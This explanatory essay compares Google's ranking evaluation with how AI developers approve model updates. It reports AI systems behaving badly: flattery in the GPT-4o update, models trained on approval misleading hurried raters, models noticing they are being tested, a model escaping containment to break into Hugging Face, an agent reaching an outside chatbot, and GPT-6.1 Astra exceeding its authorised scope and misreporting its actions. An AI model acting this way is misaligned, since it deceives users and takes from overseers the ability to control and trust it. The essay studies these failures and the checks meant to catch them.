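A ranking system predicts which pages will help a searcher, and so does a language-model judge. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that retrieval and evaluation are therefore the same problem. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) supports this argument with its finding that models built to rank search results, when used as judges, beat the language-model judge UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of cases.

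A judge is less reliable when it makes the same mistakes as the ranking system. In an invented example, the current ranking for the query "how to remove a tick" orders pages by how useful they are. An engineer proposes ordering them by a language model's rating instead, and the same model judges the result.

| Page | Real usefulness | Model's rating | Current position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
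| Health service's short instructions | 90 | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| Hiking club's illustrated guide | 70 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Long article that recommends petroleum jelly | 40 | 90 | 3 | 1 |
| Shop that sells tweezers | 20 | 30 | 4 | 4 |

With position weights like those in Google's IS score, the current ranking scores 64 and the new one scores 73 on the model's ratings. Based on how useful the results really are, the score falls from 69 to 53. The model overrates long articles, so it ranks one first and then rates the new ranking higher because of it. A judge with different biases might have caught the mistake.

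The new ranking already orders these four pages exactly as the model rated them, so no other order can score more than 73 on the model's ratings. Soboroff's main objection is that any answer key sets such a ceiling. A system that is better than the key will disagree with it in places and lose points where the key is wrong. He accepts that human judgments set a ceiling too, but a search engine is at least meant to serve people. He also allows that a model can be a useful judge if it has information that the systems under test lack, such as human judgments for those queries.

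In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues warned of circularity before there was much evidence of it. Clarke and Dietz later showed how it could happen at TREC. One of the 2024 teams built an entry to exploit automatic judging, and it ranked 5th when the model judged the entries and 28th when people did.

A simulation also tested what would have happened if every team had used UMBRELA as the last step of its ranking. Scores based on human judgments went up, so the model improved the results, but its own judgments were no longer useful for telling the entries apart. Among the best five, tau was −0.40, meaning that the model and people ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the model's judgments but between 0.68 and 0.72 by people's.

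*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, compared rankings produced by language models with artificial rankings built from human judgments. One artificial ranking sorted the retrieved passages perfectly, and others contained deliberate errors. The table gives some of the scores for 43 queries from TREC's 2019 contest.

| Ranking | Score from human judgments | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
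|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sorted by human judgments, with one good and one bad result swapped | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Sorted by human judgments | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The perfect ranking scored well above Gemini's when people were the judges, but below it when the model was. The model judge also scored rankings by older models from outside the Gemini family above the perfect one, so the reversal isn't simply due to Gemini favouring its own work.

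The comparison is a little unfair to the model. The perfect ranking is perfect only according to the human labels, which contain mistakes, so a model that corrected some of those mistakes would also give it a lower score. But the model's judgments also missed a difference between two ordinary systems that was clear in the human judgments, and showed one elsewhere that the human judgments did not support.

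Balog and colleagues had Gemini rewrite 4,000 passages, and the model judge rated the rewritten text no higher than the original. This study therefore did not bear out the common fear that model judges favour prose written by language models. The judge's bias was instead towards the choices that language models make about relevance.

### What Google has disclosed

Google's testing platform can use a language model as a rater, but Google has not said which models it uses or how often people check the models' ratings. The DeepMind experiments used public data, so they don't show what Search does.

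Some of the advice in them would matter a great deal to Google, though. Balog and colleagues warn against using a model only to fill gaps in a set of human ratings, because then different judges have rated the systems being compared. Google's archive of old ratings could lead to exactly this. Suppose people rated the archived pages and a model rates the new ones, 5 points too generously. If a change puts a new page in first place for 600 of 15,000 queries, the IS score rises by:

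600 × 5 × 0.44 / 15,000 ≈ 0.09 points

That is more than the 0.06 points the useful change gained in the earlier example, and it would appear even if the new pages were no better than the old ones. Google has not said whether it mixes ratings in this way.

Training could also make the evaluation circular. If a language model supplied the scores that Google uses to train some of its ranking models, those models would learn its mistakes and then earn higher scores for repeating them when it judged their results. Microsoft has already retrained parts of Bing's ranking on a language model's labels. Thomas and colleagues report that this produced roughly six months' worth of improvement at once, but do not say how they measured it.

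Balog and colleagues recommend using model judges to save people's time, not to replace people. A model can pick the versions worth testing properly, and people can check its judgments on a representative sample.

### People judging AI answers

A rater can open a search result, read it in a few minutes and look up who wrote it. An AI answer has no author with a reputation, and it may combine several sources with claims that come from none of them. Checking the answer can take a rater longer than writing it would. If it contains a program or a diagnosis, the rater may not be able to check it at all.

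Raters' opinions also affect AI models more directly than they affect web pages. Website owners try to please Google, but a high rating doesn't itself change a page. AI developers train models on human approval, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the next version will produce more of whatever raters reward, even if that isn't quality.

Human raters reward confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than they should have. They also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores.

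People who judge answers also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined a large set of human preferences that a developer had collected for training. They found that a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of it.

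In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, so the model would have passed both human ratings and live experiments like Google's.

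In the most worrying experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models answered questions about a long text in one task and wrote short programs in the other. After training, people approved more of the answers, but the models were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

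The models had picked up habits that a hurried reader would miss, such as choosing quotations selectively or writing programs that were hard to follow but passed the simple checks people tried, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The models were small by today's standards, so the exact figures have little bearing on current ones, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. Training on approval rewards a wrong answer whenever the judge misses the error, and a more capable model can produce errors that are harder to find.

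Training of this kind lowers *s*, the share of failures that judges recognise, in the earlier calculation of how many failures a clean test allows. Suppose judges catch 60% of wrong answers before training and 40% after it. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong both times, the error rate that judges report will fall from 6% to 4%. A developer who looked only at the ratings would approve the update.

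### Do model judges avoid these mistakes?

Language models don't get tired or rush, but they are trained on human writing and often on human approval, so they may pick up human biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested model judges for 12 biases, including preferences for longer, more assertive and more flattering answers. Even strong judges were still susceptible to several of them.

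*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, 2025) found that some models rated their own answers, and those of models in the same family, higher than the quality of the answers justified. This bias could affect the results when a developer uses its current model to judge the next one.

Researchers disagree about how large this effect is. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that can't solve a problem is also likely to misjudge other solutions to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the error, rather than because the answer is its own. They estimate that accounting for this could remove about 90% of the error in measurements of self-preference. The distinction hardly matters for an approval decision, because the model selects the wrong answer in both cases.

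One possible safeguard is to add a second judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this with five recent models from three companies. The models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted, and the researchers used the verdicts to rank nine chatbots. The two best judges ordered only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots differently from the voters, while the worst ordered 15 differently.

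Voters clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 of the pairs. Two small models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, each identified 22 of these favourites. Both were wrong about the same pair, so comparing their verdicts didn't reveal the error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was correct on 7 of them. Requiring it to agree with one of the other models removed most of its errors, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a developer wouldn't know whether its judge was as accurate as the first two models or as error-prone as GPT-6 Luna.

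Anthropic's largest judge agreed with the voters less than its smallest one did. This could mean that the larger model is a worse judge or that it detects errors voters miss, and the votes alone can't show which.

### Public votes on chatbots

Those votes came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. It resembles a side-by-side experiment in which the searchers are the raters. Arena reported in June 2026 that more than 10 million people used the site each month and that users had cast over 82 million votes.

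The site turns votes into scores using a formula from chess. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, the chance that it wins a vote is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time.

Voters know what they wanted to ask, and hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty from affecting their votes. But they can still judge answers by appearance. In a 2024 analysis called *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who helped run the site, added terms to the formula for each answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type. Length had by far the largest effect. After they corrected for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

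The correction is useful but can't be exact, because some long answers win by containing more of what the person needed, and the formula removes part of that credit too.

A single vote is also a noisy measure. The Arena team had twelve models judge 1,460 votes from 2026, according to Han and Kim. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the models share a bias, or many voters choose carelessly or have unusual tastes. When Han and Kim averaged many votes on the same two chatbots, the judges shared far fewer errors, which gives some support to the second explanation.

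Averaging doesn't help if developers choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million votes on 243 models and found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site also didn't guarantee that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use.

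Singh and colleagues estimate that publishing the best of ten versions can raise a developer's score by about 100 points. If ten equally good versions each had a typical error of 10 points, the best would score about 15 points too high by luck, so most of the gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the versions. This is the same problem as with Google's repeated tests of its shopping changes, except that here a developer can also learn what voters like and train for it. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a set of similar questions.

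Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Arena said several of their claims were unsupported by evidence. It said it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice also gives the leading companies more data.

### When a model recognises a test

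A search engine returns the same results to a rater as to anyone else who enters the same query from the same location, but a language model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

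A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. If it does, the ratings describe behaviour that users won't see, and more raters or stricter guidelines can't correct that. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use, such as by building them from real conversations. Monitoring real use also helps. This is a reason to pair ratings with live experiments, as Google does, though it hardly applies to Search. But monitoring only catches changes in behaviour that users notice or that someone looks for.

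### Experts, guidelines and aided judges

Experts see faults that other judges miss. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in diet and mental health to choose the better answer in pairs of AI answers. A language model used as a judge made the same choice 68% of the time for diet and 64% for mental health, while random choices would have matched about half the time.

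Developers cannot have a doctor or lawyer read every answer, but experts can write down what to look for. Doctors did this in the study of health questions in Google's AI Overviews, and the model judge then caught mistakes that it had missed on a general check. Microsoft's judge also improved when its instructions split relevance into topic and trustworthiness. Good guidelines help both people and models find faults, at least those that someone has anticipated.

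Judges can also get help evaluating an answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used reading questions from the same collection as Wen and colleagues, but did not let the judges see the text. Two copies of a strong model argued for opposing answers and could quote passages, and the system checked that the quotes were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, against 60% without the debate. Having the weaknesses in each argument pointed out made up for much of the judges' limited expertise and lack of access to the text.

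In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of computer code, a task closer to ordinary rating work. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. It also reported errors that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many errors as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

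Showing judges a model's grade helps them less than showing them something they can check, such as a criticism or a quotation. At TREC in 2024, some assessors saw the model's grade for each passage before giving their own. Upadhyay and colleagues found that this brought no clear benefit over using the model alone. Soboroff warns that people trust a computer's suggestions more than they should, and proposes having the model look for assessors' mistakes instead. Debate and criticism both worked on material that could be checked, because the text in the debates could be quoted and the code being criticized could be run. Advice about a marriage or a career can't be checked in these ways, and flattery is hardest to spot in such advice.

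## AI model updates approved on tests, usage data and testers' opinions

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days after the update had reached all users, the company began withdrawing it because the updated model flattered people. The update had done well in OpenAI's stored tests, and people in a live experiment had liked it. Only some of the company's own testers had doubts. This is the closest AI counterpart to a Google launch decision, because OpenAI had several kinds of evidence that conflicted and later explained how it had weighed them.

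### The evidence OpenAI had

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good report on a service outage.

An update of this kind starts with more training, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Engineers try many adjustments to this training separately, combine the promising ones in a single model, and review that model before release.

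| OpenAI's evidence | How OpenAI collected it | Nearest equivalent at Google | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The IS score on a query sample | Generally good |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff spent time talking to the model | Engineers reading individual results | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
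| Safety evaluations | Tests mainly of what a malicious user could do with the model, and of answers about suicide and health | No close equivalent | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | A small number of users got the new model, and OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage | A live experiment with separate groups | Users seemed to like it |

None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on a model, but had not yet turned this research into tests that an update must pass.

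OpenAI therefore had to choose between good results from tests and usage data and the "subjective flags" of its expert testers. It launched the update because users had responded well, and has since said this was "the wrong call". The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI didn't announce it because it expected the change to be subtle.

By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

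OpenAI found that the update not only flattered users but also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive decisions and agreed with people's doubts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

### How three good changes can make a bad one

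OpenAI's early explanation was that each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but several together may have made the model sycophantic. One adjustment added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Together, the adjustments weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

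An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user approval, the total reward is:

reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × approval score

User approval starts with a weight of 10%, and each of three adjustments adds 10 percentage points.

| Adjustments included | Weight on approval | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
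|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Any one | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Any two | 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| All three | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If an engineer tried the adjustments one at a time or in pairs, training would still favour the candid answer. With all three, it would favour the flattering one. Real reward signals don't combine this neatly, but the example shows why good results from testing adjustments separately are weak evidence of how they will work together.

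Training on the thumbs data also made the A/B test less informative, because OpenAI then used users' approval as evidence that the model was good. A model trained partly to win approval should be expected to get it, whether or not it leaves people better off. Oard criticised Google's use of rater scores for the same reason.

### Which stage failed

The offline tests missed the sycophancy because OpenAI had not written a test for it. Google had a similar gap before Project Owl, when its rater guidelines did not yet describe the kind of page that denied the Holocaust. Unlike Google, OpenAI had already covered the problem in its written guidance. Its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

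A check would have been cheap, because the fault was common. Suppose the old model wrongly agrees with 20% of users who are mistaken, and the new one with 35%. If OpenAI tries 200 such prompts on each model, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

The 15-point difference is more than three times that. Google might have needed millions of samples to find the rare query about eating rocks, but 200 prompts and a judge with the right instructions would probably have revealed the problem with this update.

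The A/B test correctly measured what users liked, but it couldn't show whether the update was good, and OpenAI's mistake was to rely on it for that. Google's search staff had learned to distrust clicks as a measure of page quality and let raters overrule them, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI let users' approval overrule its experts. The missing test was the earlier failure, but the launch decision was the last chance to stop the update, and the reviewers already had a reason to pause.

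The testers' concern was a weak reason to reject the update. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers raise a vague concern about 70% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. Among 1,000 updates, they would raise concerns about 35 faulty ones and 190 sound ones, so an update that worries them has a 16% chance of being seriously faulty. Rejecting every such update would waste a lot of good work, but ignoring the concern would also be wrong, because these updates are three times as likely to be faulty as the average update. The sensible response is to ask the testers what bothers them and write a test for it, which might take a few days.

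OpenAI could easily have handled these investigations. It had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at these rates it would investigate roughly one update a year. If it launched changes as often as Google, it would investigate more than 1,000 a year.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch. Before April 2025, it had mostly tracked progress on deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and had not let them block a launch directly. OpenAI also promised to block launches based on testers' judgments or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It didn't specify how serious a tester's concern must be to block a launch, or who decides.

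OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early. Volunteers can explain what they dislike, much as Google's raters do in a side-by-side experiment, whereas a thumbs-down includes no explanation. But they are likely to be enthusiasts, so their tastes may differ from the public's. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

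OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This remedy is less convincing. It would help if the appeal of flattery wears off, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering answers were more willing to use the model again. A measure based on whether users return could therefore reward the same fault.

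### Faults outside the model

A developer can also make a model's answers worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs | August 5 | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
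| Engineers misconfigured some servers | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| New code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | August 25 or 26 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | September 4 and 12 |

Anthropic normally checks such changes with standard tests, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them first to a small "canary" group. A canary release resembles a live experiment, but engineers use it mainly to look for malfunctions. None of these checks caught the faults. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass.

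The first fault was also too rare to affect an average. It began with 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose the model normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. The overall score would then fall by 0.16 percentage points. By the formula for live experiments, detecting such a fall takes:

16 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.0016² = 1 million questions for each version

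On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers sent far more of them to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. At that rate, the test score would fall by 3.2 points, and 2,500 questions for each version would be enough to detect the drop. But engineers would see it only if they ran the test on the servers the public was using after August 29. Nobody had reason to connect the complaints with a routine change, and the fault that caused them had passed its checks more than three weeks before that change.

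The fault also affected people unevenly, which the average didn't show. Anthropic's system tended to keep a person on the same server, so someone whose first message went to the wrong one often got several bad answers in a row. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected.

Anthropic can't confirm that answers are identical before and after a change, as Google does with search results, because a language model picks each word partly at random. The compiler bug was even harder to catch because it appeared only with certain settings and could disappear when an engineer turned on a debugging tool.

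Users' complaints eventually led Anthropic to the faults. The complaints began in early August, but for weeks the company couldn't distinguish them from the usual negative feedback. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

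### How OpenAI approves releases in 2026

The equivalent accounts from 2026 are mostly about models that did harm before anyone had approved them for release. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The one mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

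The break-in took place in July 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a stricter three-stage process of research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

Before employees can use a model in their work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring systems would detect it if it didn't. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction. 日本時事新聞 reports that other tests replay records of employees' past sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model would behave. This method closely resembles Google's query sample, since both use real past requests that the engineer didn't pick.

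Employees' use of the model then serves as a kind of live experiment. The model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, and OpenAI monitors everything it does. Employees are a poor sample of the public, but their use gives better evidence about safety than thumbs-up ratings do, because OpenAI looks at what the model did as well as whether people liked it. Before a public release, the company reviews the alerts from this stage, runs more safety tests and has outsiders test its most capable models.

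Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. A worrying test result doesn't necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the framework's highest. The company strengthened its safeguards and released the model that month.

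OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants use them. Unlike a Google launch report, a safety case puts the burden on the team to show that its model is safe, so a weak test makes approval harder to get. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't yet claim to meet the standard.

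These reviews concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for European and Californian rules, overlaps with the first. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The sycophantic update would probably have fallen outside that definition, because it did a little harm to each of many people and no single incident would have come near either limit. OpenAI's chance of catching a similar update now depends more on the behaviour tests it added in 2025.

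### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was nearly ready. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, and expected it to handle more complex tasks with less help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

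The evidence came from alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two of them. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The combination is dangerous because users have no reason to look for damage if an agent exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions.

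The decision was the opposite of the one in April 2025. OpenAI expected the model to be more useful but rejected it because of its behaviour. This also had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI gave up the release a day before its yearly developer event, and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic.

But judging a model by whether it does worse than the last one is a relative standard, and the last one may not have been safe. On the day OpenAI's decision became public, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, for example by inventing identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result hard to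 interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

OpenAI kept the underlying model and said it would use it for later versions while working on the faults. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Repairing a model and retesting it is normal engineering, as it was when Google revised its shopping changes, but it carries the same risk that a version will pass by luck. If OpenAI adjusts a model until it does well on two known tests, only new tests can show whether the deception is gone or now occurs only in situations the old tests don't cover.

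### Outsiders who can look but not decide

Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it. He argues that each developer gains from having the best model on the market and that a cautious company loses customers to a less cautious one, so governments should judge whether a model is safe to release. The pressure on Google's search team in 2019 suggests he is right to worry, since the outcome depended on Gomes being willing to resist.

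Developers have begun to let outsiders test their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company began using independent testers before release with GPT-4. For GPT-5, such testers examined deception, attacks on computer systems and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other risks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, which compared the model with earlier ones.

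In these arrangements, outsiders mostly test the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, describes assessments that also cover the company's safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work on site, within an agreed scope. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Anthropic had announced its own outside assessors in October. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and that the pilot looks much more restrictive.

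| Decision or check | Who judges | Main evidence | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's staff | Offline tests, an A/B test and testers' impressions | OpenAI |
| Release reviews, November 2026 | OpenAI's staff, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Tests of behaviour and safeguards, alerts from employees' use, outside tests | OpenAI's leadership |
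| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's staff | Two alignment tests | OpenAI, which did |
| Embedded assessments | Four outside organisations | What they find within the agreed scope | OpenAI's leadership, though critical findings could embarrass it |

Google has no equivalent outside assessor for Search. Its raters work for outside companies, but they see only a few results at a time and don't publish anything. An assessor who had seen the testers' doubts in April 2025 could at least have asked OpenAI to explain why it was going ahead with the update.

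### How a model update differs from a ranking change

| | Ranking change at Google | Model update |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often reorders a few results for some queries | Can alter almost every answer |
| Number | 4,781 launches in 2023, including changes to the page | Five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year |
| Written specification | Rater guidelines | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution |
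| Harm before release | Users see nothing until the live experiment | A model with access to tools can damage real systems |
| Undoing it | Google controls the ranking and can change it back | About a day for GPT-4o, but impossible once people have copies of the model |

The first row makes rating much more expensive. Reusing old ratings brought the standard error in the earlier ranking example down to 0.02 points. A model update rewords nearly every answer, so there is little to reuse. If the scores for old and new answers to the same question differ with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error for 15,000 questions is:

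30 / √15,000 ≈ 0.24 points

Reducing it to 0.02 would take 2.25 million questions. This is one reason developers use language models as judges, despite the weaknesses experiments have found in them.

A developer also has trouble identifying which part of a model update caused a problem. Google tests and launches most changes separately, while OpenAI combines many adjustments in one model. OpenAI could make GPT-4o less flattering by rewriting the system prompt, but once the model was trained, it could not remove the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and keep the other adjustments.

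The small number of updates limits what a developer can learn about its own tests. Google could degrade its ranking on purpose and compare the IS score with people's use of Search. Five updates would give OpenAI only five data points for checking whether its offline scores predicted anything about users, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to pass the usual 5% threshold. Releases have become more frequent since then. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, counts three new models in September 2026. But these were different models, so they are harder to treat as repeated trials of one process.

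Google and OpenAI both have written specifications. A new rule in Google's guidelines can affect every test once raters have learned it. OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a starting point for shaping how the model behaves, but a rule in it doesn't affect a launch decision until someone writes a test for it.

Google starts with cheap tests on stored queries partly because they can't hurt anyone, but testing the most capable AI models now can. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise exploited a badly configured part of the network to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's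 output within 35 seconds of an order. In November, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. Some of the most capable models would need approval before testing begins.

Live tests are also riskier for AI models than for search. In April 2025, a test on 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have reached 500,000 people, some of them asking about an illness or a marriage. A searcher can easily open another result, but someone in a long conversation with a flattering model may not see a second opinion. Restoring the old model also doesn't undo decisions people made on the new model's advice.

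None of OpenAI's remedies after release would work for an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the numbers that make it run. The developer can publish a better version, but people can keep the old one and run it without the developer's monitoring system or system prompt. Open-weight models are not far behind the leading ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that V4, which it released in 2026, was three to six months behind them, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs all its evidence before release, including the kind that OpenAI got only from the first weekend of public use.

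### Better pairing, or different evidence?

OpenAI concluded that it should combine its evidence better. It had test scores, usage data and expert opinion, but it gave too little weight to the experts, who had noticed a real problem. On this view, the GPT-4o update supports Google's approach, since OpenAI had the right kinds of evidence and would have avoided the mistake by investigating why they conflicted. The Anthropic case also supports it, because users noticed faults that Anthropic's tests had missed.

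Others would object that users' preferences are the wrong evidence for safety, however carefully a company weighs them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that a sycophantic model may win approval by exploiting quirks in the people who judge it. If so, their approval measures how well the flattery worked. Users would find the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra just as hard to judge, since they can't mark down an action the model has concealed.

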